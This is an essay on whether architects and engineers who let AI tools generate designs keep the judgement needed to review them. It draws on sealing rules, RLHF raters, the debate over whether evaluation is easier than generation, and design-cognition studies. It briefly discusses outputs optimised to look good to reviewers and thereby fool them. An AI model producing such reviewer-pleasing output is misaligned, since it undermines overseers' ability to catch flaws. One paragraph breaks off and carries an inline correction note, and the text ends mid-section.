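# Can experts still judge AI-generated designs after they stop generating designs themselves?

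## Why does overseeing AI design depend on human judgement?

Design is deciding what a building, product, interface or machine part should be before anyone makes it. Designers generate candidate designs and judge them, telling better candidates from worse ones and noticing faults. Usually the same person has done both, often within the same hour. For example, an architect lays out a floor plan, sees that the stair blocks the daylight, and redraws the plan.

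Generative design tools, which propose designs from a prompt or a set of requirements, allow people to split these activities. An architect who used to work up three or four layouts for a house can ask a tool for fifty and spend the time choosing among them. In *If AI can do most of what we think an architect does*, the architect Piers Taylor (2026) writes that AI can already "generate endless options", and tells colleagues to stop treating the production of drawings and images as their whole claim to value. The American Institute of Architects' *Guidance for the Responsible Use of AI by Architecture and Design Firms* (2025) lists rapid concept generation among the uses open to firms.

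Engineers are also adopting AI tools. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter to licence holders from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, reports a noticeable national increase in the use of AI tools to generate plans and technical analyses. *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from PEGNL, the engineering regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, says such tools are already part of its members' practice.

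People who let an AI system generate ideas but still choose or approve the results are delegating. They oversee the system by checking, correcting and approving its work, and how well they do this depends on their design judgement. It is an open question whether people keep that judgement, which professional licensing and the training of AI systems both rely on, once they stop generating designs themselves.

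### Professional sign-off

In the United States, a licensed architect or engineer must seal the drawings for most sizeable buildings before construction can start. The seal is a stamp or digital image with the professional's name and registration number. Under the Alabama Administrative Code's *The Architect's Seal*, an architect who seals a document declares that it is their own work or was produced under their "responsible control". Rules published by the Iowa Legislature (2025) generally allow architects to seal work only if they have direct professional knowledge of it and direct supervisory control over it.

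The fullest definition of responsible control, from the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), is ultimate authority over a project's design and technical decisions, combined with the "knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate, and integrate" them. An architect who had the final word on every drawing but could no longer recognise a bad escape route would therefore fall short of the definition. NCARB has asked practitioners whether the wording adequately allows for the use of AI. According to Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*, the council planned to reassess what responsible control involves, while insisting that licensed architects stay accountable for everything under their seal.

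The engineers' counterpart, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. Under it, engineers must check AI outputs independently before using them and must not use AI to practise outside their own competence. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees, but Idaho has not made it law. In *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), the papers for NCEES's August meeting, a committee also proposed stating in the model licensing law that a seal represents responsible control of the sealed document.

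Mississippi has gone further with a binding rule. The Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *New Architect Rules Effective June 8, 2026* (2026) forbid architects to delegate critical decision-making to automated systems or AI. This raises the question of whether an architect who picks one of fifty schemes proposed by a tool has delegated a critical decision, since the architect chose the scheme but only from the options the tool generated.

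Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, wrote about AI-assisted work in a personal capacity in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026). Cornett suggests that investigators handling a complaint about such work ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the licensee used it properly and under professional oversight, and whether the licensee accepted full responsibility for the output. Cornett also suggests that firms first use AI for scheduling and correspondence, and gain experience there before using it for anything that needs a seal.

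All of this gives professionals a strong reason to check AI-generated designs, but it doesn't ensure that they can. NCEES tells engineers to maintain competence in their practice, but the training it recommends is about using AI well. The AIA requires review by "qualified professionals", assuming that people who earned a qualification still have the skills it certified.

### Ratings that train AI systems

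Human judgement also acts as a check earlier, while developers are still training a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people two outputs for the same request and ask which is better. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

A fairly small number of human choices can steer a model this way. OpenAI used about 50,000 comparisons and about 300,000 training episodes for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Jan Leike, who wrote it while working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, also estimated that any two raters agreed about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, so the answer to roughly a quarter of the comparisons depended on which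 rater OpenAI asked.

Collecting thousands of comparisons tends to average out raters' random disagreements, but not the blind spots they share. Suppose raters compare pictures of kitchens and choose by light and finish, and almost nobody notices when the oven door would hit the island. The reward model will then give high scores to kitchens with that fault, and further training will not remove it.

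Sign-off and training can also affect each other, since developers can use people's everyday approvals and corrections as training data. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of a feedback loop in which long use of AI weakens people's oversight, and training on their feedback then reinforces the weakness. Their position paper builds on earlier research and presents the loop as a possibility that nobody has yet measured from end to end.

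### Is judging easier than generating?

Both checks make sense only if judging a design takes a person much less effort than producing one. Otherwise, an engineer reviewing a bridge might as well design it again. Leike states this premise as "evaluation is easier than generation" and considers it true across many fields.

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Computer science has a formal version of this idea in the widely believed conjecture that P does not equal NP, meaning that a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems it cannot quickly solve. Leike adds that people who could never build a smartphone can compare two of them, and that spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play in.

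Leike's most telling evidence comes from expert work with no answer key. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes upwards of 1,000 hours, while four reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours in total judging it. When two committees assessed the same papers separately, they agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject, and on accepting the top-rated papers 94 per cent of the time. The 77 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Committees can also agree and both be wrong. Still, the reviewers were plainly detecting something real about the papers in about one per cent of the time it took to write them.

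The best case against the premise is *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. He argues that the P and NP argument is nearly circular because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside that class, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, any programmer can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method exists for deciding whether any given program will stop. This is because the programmer can choose to write something simple, but the checker has to handle every possible program.

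In structural design, too, checking a design can be harder than producing one. An engineer who needs a beam can take a standard section, make it generously deep and be confident that it will hold. Checking an unfamiliar lattice from a generative tool requires the engineer to think through every member under every load that might act on the building.

One commenter on the post objected that a reviewer does not have to accept hard cases and can return any work whose soundness is not obvious. The commenter added that people can usually confirm a flaw quickly once somebody points it out, so AI systems could help by finding flaws for people to confirm. Leike reports an experiment in which people with a model's critiques found 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone. Another commenter replied that confirming a particular flaw is different from confirming that no flaws remain, and an engineer's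 seal is much closer to the second.

Wentworth's other argument seems to me​ning

(Correction: delete the unfinished sentence just above. The paragraph should read as follows.)

Wentworth's other argument applies more directly to buildings. Wentworth says reviewing a paper looks easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that almost no one would feel competent to review if the penalty for missing an error were death. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* adds that optimising work to look promising to a reviewer will also produce work that fools the reviewer. This can happen without ill intent, since a designer who picks the most appealing of fifty options screens out flaws that spoil the picture but can miss those that don't affect how it looks.

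Leike concedes that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and leaves open how much easier evaluating is than generating when the judge gets no feedback from the real world. Architects often lack that feedback because they have to approve a design before it is built.

The premise therefore holds better for some properties of a design than for others. Anyone can see whether a room has a window, but finding out whether it overheats in August requires running a simulation or waiting for summer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sorts tasks by how difficult the result is to validate and how subjective success is, and gives designing a compelling logo as an example of a highly subjective task. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth observes that if checking is generally easy, delegation is viable in some deep and general sense,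 so it matters a great deal whether easily checked properties dominate.

Even if the premise is true, it only compares the effort of two tasks for people who are already competent. It does not explain how they became competent or how they stay that way. NeurIPS reviewers, for example, are mostly researchers who write papers themselves, so their record cannot show how well they would review after ten years without writing any.

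### Measuring judgement

Testing whether judgement has declined requires an outside criterion, such as test results, audience response or a panel's ratings. Researchers can use it to measure how many faults a reviewer catches and how many sound designs the reviewer wrongly rejects. They can also count how often the reviewer prefers the better of two designs, which matters when every option is acceptable and the reviewer must choose one. Finally, they can ask how sure the reviewer is and check whether that confidence is accurate. About nine in ten of the designs a reviewer passes with 90 per cent confidence should prove sound. Accurate confidence matters because it helps reviewers recognise when to order a test or ask a colleague.

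A single score can mislead when comparing reviewers. In an invented example, 10 of 100 designs have a serious flaw and the rest are sound. Two reviewers each wrongly reject 9 sound designs, but the first catches 9 of the flawed designs and the second catches 6. A third reviewer approves everything. The first and third reviewers both score 90% for accuracy, although the third catches no flaws.

| Invented reviewer | Flaws caught | Designs accepted | Flawed designs among them | Correct verdicts |
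|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 9 flaws | 9 of 10 | 82 | 1 (1.2%) | 90 of 100 |
| Catches 6 flaws | 6 of 10 | 85 | 4 (4.7%) | 87 of 100 |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 90 of 100 |

The second reviewer gives only three fewer correct verdicts than the first but approves four times as many flawed designs. The reviewer who approves everything gives as many correct verdicts as the best reviewer but catches none of the flawed designs.

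Offices rarely have the numbers to fill in such a table, because a flaw that reviewers miss may stay hidden for years, and nobody builds the rejected designs to see whether they would have worked. Leike suggests deliberately improving or worsening an output, then checking whether reviewers can tell.

### Why a reviewer might miss a flaw

People can lose a skill when they stop using it, which is called deskilling. For example, a reviewer who once caught nine flaws might catch only six a few years later. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies reporting deskilling among people who rely on AI.

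A recent graduate may also catch six, without ever having been able to catch nine. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. The Royal Architectural Institute of Canada (RAIC, 2026) addresses this risk by calling on the profession to ensure that students and interns still develop judgement through mentorship and practice.

Even a skilled reviewer may judge designs badly under poor conditions. The tool may show a polished rendering but leave out the cross-section, or the reviewer may have only an hour for fifty options. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant requests for approval stop looking closely, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues raise the question of how many AI agents one expert can oversee before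 fatigue and errors mount.

Poor review conditions, deskilling and never-skilling can produce identical scores, so a single test cannot separate them. Retesting the reviewer with more time and better drawings would show whether conditions caused the score. Detecting deskilling requires an earlier score from the same person, and detecting never-skilling requires a comparison with people who trained without the tool. The remedies also differ, since an expert who scored poorly because of fatigue or incomplete drawings may not need retraining.

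The skill that may fall into disuse is generating designs, which is easily confused with manual drawing, meaning drawing with a pencil or pen. An architect who models a house in CAD (computer-aided design, software for drawing and modelling designs that a person has thought up) no longer draws manually but still generates the design, while one who traces a plan proposed by an AI system draws manually without generating anything. Manual drawing may have effects of its own. Yeung (2025) argues in *The Plan and the Prompt* that the labour of drawing and erasing lines made architects more economical with them. But if architects' judgement suffered when they stopped drawing manually, that would not establish what happens to it when they stop thinking up the building.

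## How could making designs teach someone to judge them?

Architecture students spend much of their training in a design studio. A teacher gives the class a brief and a site, each student works up a design, and the teacher reviews it at intervals. The studio is meant to make students better at judging designs, although they mostly generate them there. If generating designs teaches judgement, students who let an AI system propose the designs could fail to develop it. Practising architects who do the same might find that their judgement gets worse.

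The best-known account of how generating and judging fit together comes from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think as they work. In *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, a chapter of his book *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Schön describes designing as a cycle in which a designer draws something, looks at what the drawing implies for the rest of the design, and responds with another change. So many things in a building affect one another that every change has unintended results, which Schön calls "back-talk". A good designer notices these results, decides whether they are welcome, and sometimes rethinks the whole problem because of them.

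### A school on a slope

Schön's main example is a twenty-minute studio review. Petra, a first-year student, has spent several weeks designing an elementary school and is stuck because she can't fit the shape of the building to the contours of a sloping site. She has had more luck with the classrooms. Six seemed too small to do much with, so she merged them in pairs into three larger L-shapes.

Her teacher, Quist, lays tracing paper over her drawings and begins to redesign the school as he talks. He thinks the site is too irregular to determine the building's shape, so Petra should impose a geometry of her own, "even if it is arbitrary", and see what follows. He sees a set of parallel lines in the L-shapes, so he cuts the three classrooms into the hill as three steps.

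Quist then works out the effects of stepping the classrooms. The ground falls by at most 15 feet across them, which allows steps of up to five feet, so the roof of each classroom will stand about five feet above the ground at the next level up. That is roughly the height of the tallest child, and Quist sees that these places could become nooks for children, though he had not stepped the classrooms for that purpose. Schön points out that a much larger or smaller drop would have ruled out the nooks.

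The steps also create problems. Each change of level needs a retaining wall, so Quist must consider where walls or stairs should go. He imagines the gallery beside the classrooms as a soft area, perhaps a kind of garden. He finds a spot for the kindergarten, which suggests where the administration might go. He checks the plan against the hill and finds that it now "works slightly" with the contours, which is good enough. He extends the gallery so that people can look down from it, and suggests reshaping the cafeteria to catch the sun in both summer and winter.

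By this point the gallery, which Petra had thought of as a passage, has become the main idea of the scheme. Quist calls one position for the administration block horrible because it ruins "the whole idea". Petra had already complained that the block was in the way of the gym, but Quist's objection rests on an idea that did not exist when the review began.

Schön concludes that a designer tests each change by asking whether its results are desirable, whether it fits the commitments that earlier changes created, and what new problems or opportunities it opens up. A reviewer with only a finished plan can ask the first question. To answer the other two, the reviewer has to know how the design came about or work it out again.

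Quist is also reviewing a design that someone else generated. He judges Petra's design by drawing over it and generating his own version. If other experts review the same way, those who can no longer generate designs would lose one way of checking them. A single review can't show how common this method is, though, and Schön offers no outside evidence that Quist's version of the school would have been better than Petra's. Schön sorts the considerations that designers use into twelve groups, and the review leaves out some of them, including cost.

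### What designers notice in their own drawings

Schön and Wiggins (1992), in *Kinds of Seeing in Designing*, look more closely at Petra's L-shaped classrooms. She switched to the L shape to get a better scale. When she looked at the result, she noticed that it also put neighbouring grades side by side, which she had wanted for educational reasons. It gave her a space that felt like a home base and outdoor areas she could imagine children using.

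According to Schön and Wiggins, Petra could hardly have planned all this, because she did not know in advance everything her change would affect, and nobody can keep so many considerations in mind at once. Drawing let her deal with scale first and the rest afterwards. After finding the home base, she would hesitate to make any later change that spoiled it.

Schön and Wiggins suggest how designing might build lasting judgement. By the end of the project, Petra may have a better feeling for which school layouts suit which uses, and she may start her next project with several of these considerations in mind at once. This is close to a full theory of how making designs teaches someone to judge them, but they present it as speculation. They warn that a short transcript is "slender evidence", and say that researchers know very little about how designers develop new ways of seeing.

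In *The Backtalk of Self-Generated Sketches* (2003), Gabriela Goldschmidt argues that architects read more out of their early sketches than they put into them. She describes a nine-year-old, Naomi, doing something similar. Naomi drew a woman in a dress, found that she had made the dress too wide, and decided that the woman was pregnant, which suited the love story she was telling about the picture. In *What Does Drawing Reveal about Thinking?* (1999), the psychologist Barbara Tversky, who studied architects' sketches with Masaki Suwa, similarly describes designers putting an idea on paper, examining and reinterpreting it, and then drawing again. For experienced designers, looking at the drawing prompts thoughts about the shapes and arrangement of its parts.

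An architect could also make discoveries in an AI-generated plan, since it too contains shapes that nobody intended. Goldschmidt reports that when she and Hernan Casakin gave architectural designers pictures to look at, judges rated their designs as more creative. She hypothesizes that designers' own sketches usually help more for the same mental effort, because designers control what goes into them but find useful clues in other pictures by chance. A generated plan falls between the two, since the architect controls the prompt but not the lines.

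### Finding out what the problem is

Designers seldom start with a complete list of what a good solution must do. Much of the evidence comes from protocol studies, in which researchers ask people to think aloud while they design and then analyse the recordings. Nigel Cross's *Design Cognition* (2001) describes the earliest one, in which Charles Eastman recorded architects in 1970 and found that they always produced part of the design first and then worked out its qualities.

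This habit seems to come with training. Cross reports an experiment by Bryan Lawson, who gave the same kind of task to scientists and architects. The scientists tried to discover the structure of the problem, while the architects proposed one high-scoring solution after another until one proved acceptable. When Lawson repeated the experiment with first-year students of the two subjects, he did not find this difference.

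Researchers call the process co-evolution, meaning that the designer's understanding of the problem develops along with the solution. In *Expertise in design* (2004), Cross describes how he and Kees Dorst observed it in experienced industrial designers. The designers found part of the problem's structure and used it to generate early ideas. They developed those ideas and used what they learned to see more of the structure. They repeated this until the problem and solution matched.

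Some standards for judging a design therefore appear only during the work. In a study of mechanical engineers, David Ullman and colleagues distinguished constraints given in the brief from those designers add from their own knowledge and those they derive while exploring a particular solution. For example, a client might ask for a house with three bedrooms, and the architect knows without being told that the stairs need headroom. If the architect then puts a bedroom over the garage, the floor between them has to keep out noise and fumes, a requirement no brief would mention because it arises from that particular layout.

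A reviewer choosing among fifty generated house layouts knows the client's requirements and can also apply the general rules of the trade. The derived constraints are harder to identify because each layout has its own set, which the reviewer discovers only by thinking that layout through.

Generating designs can also distort judgement. Designers often show design fixation, which means sticking too closely to an example or an early idea when better options exist. Cross cites Peter Rowe, who found that architects worked hard to rescue their first idea even when it ran into severe problems. The engineers Ullman studied patched proposals with major faults instead of rejecting them and developing better ones. Linden Ball and colleagues saw the same in final-year electronics students, who laboriously improved unsatisfactory solutions until something worked. An architect who generated none of the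 fifty houses has less reason to defend one of them. The next section covers experiments that compare creators' judgement with that of outsiders, which can show how much this matters.

### What experience adds

If making designs trains judgement, people who have made many designs should judge them differently from beginners. In *Understanding the differences between how novice and experienced designers approach design tasks*, Ahmed, Wallace and Blessing (2003) observed engineering designers and compared graduates new to the profession with much more experienced colleagues.

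According to Cross's summary of the results, the graduates worked by trial and error. They thought of a modification, carried it out, evaluated it, and then tried another, often many times. The experienced engineers also evaluated each decision before carrying it out, to judge whether it was worth taking further, and then evaluated it again at the end.

The experienced engineers judged ideas that existed only as proposals, which is much the same task as reviewing a proposal from an AI system. The comparison is consistent with years of trial and error having taught them to predict how a trial would turn out, but it doesn't establish that explanation. Experienced engineers have also seen more of their colleagues' designs and more test failures, and have stayed in a job that weaker engineers may have left. The finding also covers only when the engineers evaluated ideas, not how often their early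 verdicts were right.

Research on expertise in other fields suggests that experts draw on a large store of examples. Chess masters recognise familiar arrangements of pieces as single units, and Cross suggests that expert designers likewise store information in larger chunks than novices do. Expert designers also see the principles beneath the surface details. Raymond Dixon's *Selected Core Thinking Skills and Cognitive Strategy* describes a supporting experiment in which Ball, Ormerod and Morley asked engineers with at least seven years' experience, and master's students with little experience, to design an automated car-rental facility. The engineers more often recognised the general type of problem and applied abstract knowledge about how to solve it, while the students tended to borrow from a particular past design.

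This research does not settle whether people have to generate the examples themselves. Cross says that experts have been exposed to many problems and solutions, and a person can get that exposure by looking. In *Expertise in Professional Design* (2018), Cross retells the story of Philippe Starck, who thought of a famous lemon squeezer while eating squid. On one reconstruction, Starck then developed the idea by drawing on remembered images of other objects, and he need not have designed any of them. Schön, however, attributes Quist's confidence to his having "seen and tried" many approaches to similar sites. AI tools could greatly increase how much designers see while reducing how much they try, so it matters a great deal whether designers learn to judge by seeing or by trying.

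### Four possible mechanisms

None of these studies was designed to answer that question. In his 2001 review, Cross says that results in the field often come from studying one person or a handful of people, and that the studies have usually not been repeated. Most record what designers do and say, and they seldom score the designers' judgement against a criterion. They can therefore suggest how generating designs might improve judgement, but they can't show that it does. They point to at least four mechanisms, and delegating to an AI system would affect each one differently.

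**Remembered failures.** A designer who has watched an idea fail may recognise the same fault in somebody else's work. Cross suggests that celebrated designers' intuition may come from earlier responses that turned out to be appropriate or inappropriate. Petra spent weeks trying to force a building into the contours of an irregular slope, so she knows that this approach can fail. If an AI system had generated her school, she would have seen finished layouts but none of the discarded attempts. She could still learn about failures from critics, test reports and unhappy occupants, but more slowly than from a failed sketch. Established experts already remember failures when they start to delegate, so this loss would mainly affect learners and would be a case of never-skilling.

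**Knowledge of alternatives.** It is hard to tell that a design is mediocre without some idea of what else was possible. Designers often pursue a single concept, so an AI tool that proposes fifty might help by showing them options they would never have drawn. But more options do not always lead to better judgement. Cross describes a study in which Gerd Fricke found that engineers who generated very few concepts and engineers who generated a great many both produced poor designs. Those with too many spent their time organising the options instead of evaluating and improving them. A reviewer who relies on the tool for alternatives also cannot easily notice a good option that it never proposes.

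**A sense of constraints.** Quist saw almost at once that the site could not give the school its shape. Schön compares him to a chess master who senses what a position allows without having to play out every sequence of moves. Part of this skill is knowing where to look for trouble. Goldschmidt tells how Seymour Papert, an MIT professor, cut an opening in his kitchen wall to get a view through a hallway window, and was disappointed by how little he could see. He explained the problem to a designer using a floor plan, the only kind of drawing he had thought of. The designer drew a section, a vertical slice through the rooms, which showed at once how the height of the counter and the windowsill limited the view.

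People who review generated designs need the same instinct to ask for the missing section. Designers may acquire it by running into constraints as they work, and learners would run into far fewer if a tool satisfied the common ones without pointing them out. Simulations and checklists could make up for part of this loss, at least for constraints that someone has foreseen. Experts could also lose the instinct through disuse (deskilling), but these studies did not follow anyone who had stopped designing.

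Designers form some of their standards while working on a design. Quist rejected the position of the administration block because of what it would do to the gallery. Despite his experience, he couldn't have made that objection before drawing the gallery and seeing what it might become. This process happens within a single project and doesn't depend on stored skill. An expert who delegates for the first time might therefore judge less well that same afternoon, with no loss of ability, because the conditions of the review leave them knowing too little about the problem.

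Working with a generative tool may still help people form standards. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) gave 18 designers 20 minutes to devise an AI product with one, centred on a human value each designer chose, and interviewed them about the process. They found a back-and-forth much like Schön's cycle, except that a sketch shows designers the consequences of a line they have drawn, while an AI tool returns an interpretation of their request, with new suggestions and assumptions built in.

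The designers also recognised possible harms more readily than they could say what success would look like. Similarly, Petra told Quist that she could see a shape was wrong but struggled to find the reason. People can evidently form some standards by reacting to proposals. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues had no comparison group that generated designs without AI, so their study can't show whether those standards were as good as the ones people form by generating designs themselves.

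A medical case suggests that design knowledge can outlast the ability to generate designs. Cross describes an architect who had practised successfully before a tumour damaged the front of his brain. Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman asked him to redesign a laboratory, and gave the same task to a healthy architect with similar training. The patient understood the task and used his architectural knowledge skilfully to analyse the problem, but produced only three fragmentary proposals and an inadequate final one. Goel and Grafman did not ask him to judge other people's designs, which would have been closer to what an architect overseeing AI does, and a brain injury is very different from no longer practising a skill.

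### Does the designer have to draw?

Schön, Goldschmidt and Tversky all base their accounts on people drawing by hand, which might suggest that hand drawing itself is what matters and that architects put their judgement at risk whenever they stop. Zafer Bilda and John Gero (2006), in *Reasoning with Internal and External Representations*, tested part of this idea by asking architects to design blindfolded.

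They recruited six award-winning architects, each with more than 15 years in practice. In one session, each architect memorised a brief for a house for a painter and a dancer, studied the site, put on a blindfold and designed aloud for 45 minutes. The architect then took off the blindfold and had about five minutes to draw the design without changing it. In the other session, each architect sketched freely while designing a house on the same site for a couple with five children. Three architects did the blindfold session first and three did the sketching session first, with at least a month between sessions.

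Three senior architects then marked all the designs out of 10, without knowing that anyone had worn a blindfold.

| Average mark out of 10 | Blindfolded | Sketching |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Meeting the brief | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Practicality | 6.8 | 5.6 |

Bilda and Gero found no significant difference in overall quality between the designs architects produced blindfolded and those they produced while sketching. They also sorted everything the architects said into types of thinking. Evaluation, which included judgements about form and function, made up 15.3 per cent of the architects' mental activity when they were blindfolded and 14.7 per cent when they were sketching. In a related paper, *To sketch or not to sketch?* (2006), Bilda, Gero and Purcell conclude that expert architects don't need to sketch early in a design.

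The blindfolded designs may have received higher marks for reasons other than the blindfold. Every architect designed the artists' house blindfolded and the family house with a pencil, and the artists' brief may have been easier to satisfy. The order of the sessions also mattered, since all six architects scored higher for innovation in their second session, when they already knew the site. With only six people, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

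The architects' own impressions were a poor guide to the judges' marks. The three who began with the blindfold were frustrated. Two said they could not hold the whole layout in mind, and the group felt they would have spotted problems quickly on paper. Yet the judges thought the houses these three designed blindfolded met the brief at least as well as the ones they sketched.

Goldschmidt doubts that imagination can replace sketching when problems are complex. She cites experiments by Ilse Verstijnen and colleagues, who asked people to combine three simple shapes into something new, with or without a pencil. Sketching made no difference to how well people placed shapes next to or inside one another. It helped experienced sketchers, but not novices, to restructure the shapes, for example by changing their proportions or cutting one out of another. A two-minute puzzle is much simpler than designing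 a house, but the result suggests that drawing helps with some kinds of change more than others, and only once people are good at it.

Architects normally draw while they generate designs, but in the blindfold study they generated designs without drawing by hand. They tried arrangements in their heads, ran into conflicts and revised their plans, so they could still encounter failures and constraints and form new standards as they worked. The study therefore weakens the claim that experts' judgement depends on drawing by hand. It leaves open whether their judgement depends on generating designs, because the architects never stopped doing that.

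The study of six architects also provides little evidence about learners. The architects had spent at least 15 years in a profession that relies on sketching, and that practice may be how they learned to keep a house design in mind. Petra, who had no such experience, discovered what her L-shaped classrooms could do by looking at them on paper. She might have discovered the same things on a screen, which is a question for the research on CAD.

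## Do people who generate ideas judge better than people who only evaluate?

Studies of designers at work rarely score anyone's judgement against a standard, but Justin Berg (2016) did this for circus acts in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*. He asked circus professionals to predict how the public would respond to new acts, then compared the accuracy of people who create acts with that of managers who choose among them.

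In the circus, creators devise acts and managers decide which ones go into a show, as Louise Lee (2016) explains in an account of the research for Stanford's business school, where Berg worked. A manager looking through videos of acts is in a similar position to an architect looking through fifty layouts from an AI tool. Both choose among options they didn't generate, although the manager's options come from people.

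### Predicting what audiences will like

Berg and two circus insiders, former Cirque du Soleil creative director James Tanabe and experienced artist Lena Gutschank, collected more than 150 videos of acts from around the world. Berg used a pretest to choose 100 of them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, 339 circus professionals from 43 countries took part. Of these, 177 were creators, 120 were managers and 42 did both jobs. Berg also recruited 150 laypeople. Each participant watched ten randomly chosen acts and estimated what percentage of the public would like each act, share the video and go to see the performance. Creators also made forecasts about their own acts.

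Berg then measured how the public responded. Another 13,248 people each watched one video, with roughly 130 viewers per act. They rated how much they enjoyed it and could share it by email or on social media. Each viewer had also earned a small cash bonus and could give any amount of it to the performers.

Creators predicted how the public would respond to other people's acts more accurately than managers or laypeople did. Managers did no better than laypeople, and people who did both jobs came in between. Henrich Greve, the editor of the journal that published the study, writes in *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* (INSEAD Knowledge) that laypeople beat managers on one measure of accuracy. But creators overestimated how much the public would like their own acts.

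The creators' advantage may have been large. Writing for Your Life's *Run It By Your Peers* reports that artists judging one another's acts were about twice as accurate as managers and test audiences at predicting how often people would share the videos. Sharing is only one of the three responses, though, and a forecaster who is twice as accurate as a poor one can still often be wrong.

Much of the creators' advantage came from unusual acts. Lee reports that managers tended to undervalue acts that departed from conventional circus. Some of these acts did badly with the public, but others were among the most successful, and creators were better than managers at predicting those hits.

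### Managers who used to be creators

Most of the managers had once been creators. They are the closest match in the study to an architect who used to design buildings and now approves designs from an AI tool, and their forecasts were no better than the public's. Berg told Lee he thinks the creator's role may promote good taste and the manager's role may undermine it, although people might expect a successful creator to keep their good taste after a promotion.

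Berg did not test the managers while they were still creators, so this apparent deskilling may have other explanations. Circus companies may tend to promote creators with conventional tastes, in which case the managers never had the skill they appear to have lost. Managers may also have good reasons to be cautious, since people are more likely to notice a flop in a show than a hit that was turned down. The 42 people with both jobs did better than the pure managers, which fits the idea that continuing to create helps preserve judgement, but they may differ from other managers in many other ways.

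A person's job can change what they look for in an idea. In *Out in the Field Versus Inside in the Lab*, Zheng and Miller studied seven professionals at a small electromechanical company as they screened product ideas, and found that idea generators and executives used starkly different criteria. But an executive who rejects an idea because of its cost may fully understand its technical merits. Similarly, a circus manager who prefers a safe act may still be able to recognise a daring one that would succeed, if asked to.

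Creating also teaches less when feedback is misleading. Berg found that creators lost some of their advantage over managers if their poor ideas had succeeded with audiences. Greve describes the finding more broadly, as a weakness of creators with strong records of success, and suspects that overconfidence is the cause. Similarly, an architect who wins a prize for an awkward house could come to trust the poor instinct behind it.

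### The laboratory experiment

In his second study, Berg removed the effect of careers by randomly assigning people to act as creators, who generated ideas for new products, or as managers, who described criteria for evaluating such products. Everyone then ranked four product ideas by how successful they would be with consumers. Berg knew the correct order because he had already tested the ideas on consumers. The creators put the best idea first significantly more often than the managers did. Someone guessing at random would do so one time in four.

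Berg assigned the roles at random, so differences in who becomes a manager cannot explain the result. He attributes it to the kinds of thinking each role involves. People who generate ideas first search for new combinations that might be valuable (divergent thinking), then assess the results against what they already know (convergent thinking). Managers skip the search, so they rely too heavily on what succeeded in the past.

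One laboratory session is too short to have given these participants a store of remembered failures or a trained sense of constraints, two of the ways in which design practice might build judgement. Generating ideas seems instead to have changed their frame of mind shortly before they judged. If the circus managers did worse because they weren't in that frame of mind, they may not have lost any skill, and might have judged better after an hour of inventing acts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that generating ideas can affect judgement, but weak evidence that people become less skilled at judging when they stop generating.

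However, the best of the four products was also highly novel, so a participant who always chose the strangest product would have ranked the right one first without good judgment. Generating ideas may just make people more willing to favor unusual ones, which would help in this test but hurt in one where the strangest product failed. The circus results are some evidence against this explanation, since the pool included unusual acts that failed and creators still made more accurate forecasts overall.

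Openness to novelty helps anyone looking for a hit, but many people lack it. The Association for Psychological Science cites experiments by Jennifer Mueller and colleagues in which people who felt uncertain showed a bias against creativity that made them less able to recognise a creative idea. An engineer reviewing a design has a different task. If an AI tool proposes a roof truss with an unfamiliar joint, an engineer who has just been inventing trusses may find the joint more attractive, but still has to establish whether it will hold. The joint's unfamiliarity is a good reason to check it more carefully.

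Alternatively, listing criteria may have harmed the managers' judgement. Someone who has just written that a good product should be cheap and easy to explain will probably mark down a product that is neither. The creators could then have judged better than the managers without gaining anything from generating. A comparison with people who went straight to the ranking would separate the two effects. The nearest equivalent in the circus study is the laypeople, who neither created acts nor chose them for a living. They did worse than the creators, which suggests that creating improves judgement, but creators also know far more about the circus.

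Even if criteria make it harder to spot a hit, people who check buildings need them. Fire escape rules, for example, specify in advance what a reviewer has to look for, and the reviewer's job is to apply those rules rather than keep an open mind about them.

### Architects and public taste

Berg scored people on how well they predicted an audience's response, which is a sensible measure for circus acts. A building also has to meet its brief and be structurally sound, and someone who judges one of these qualities well may judge the others badly. Even designers who have generated designs for decades can misjudge the public's taste.

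In *Architects Predict Lay Evaluations of Large Contemporary Buildings*, Brown and Gifford (2001) asked 25 practising architects from a Canadian city to predict how a typical non-architect would rate 42 large buildings from the 1980s and 1990s. The architects, who averaged 22 years in practice, viewed slides and rated each building from 1 ("terrible architecture") to 10 ("excellent architecture"). Brown and Gifford compared these predictions with ratings from 27 laypeople and with eight other architects' own ratings.

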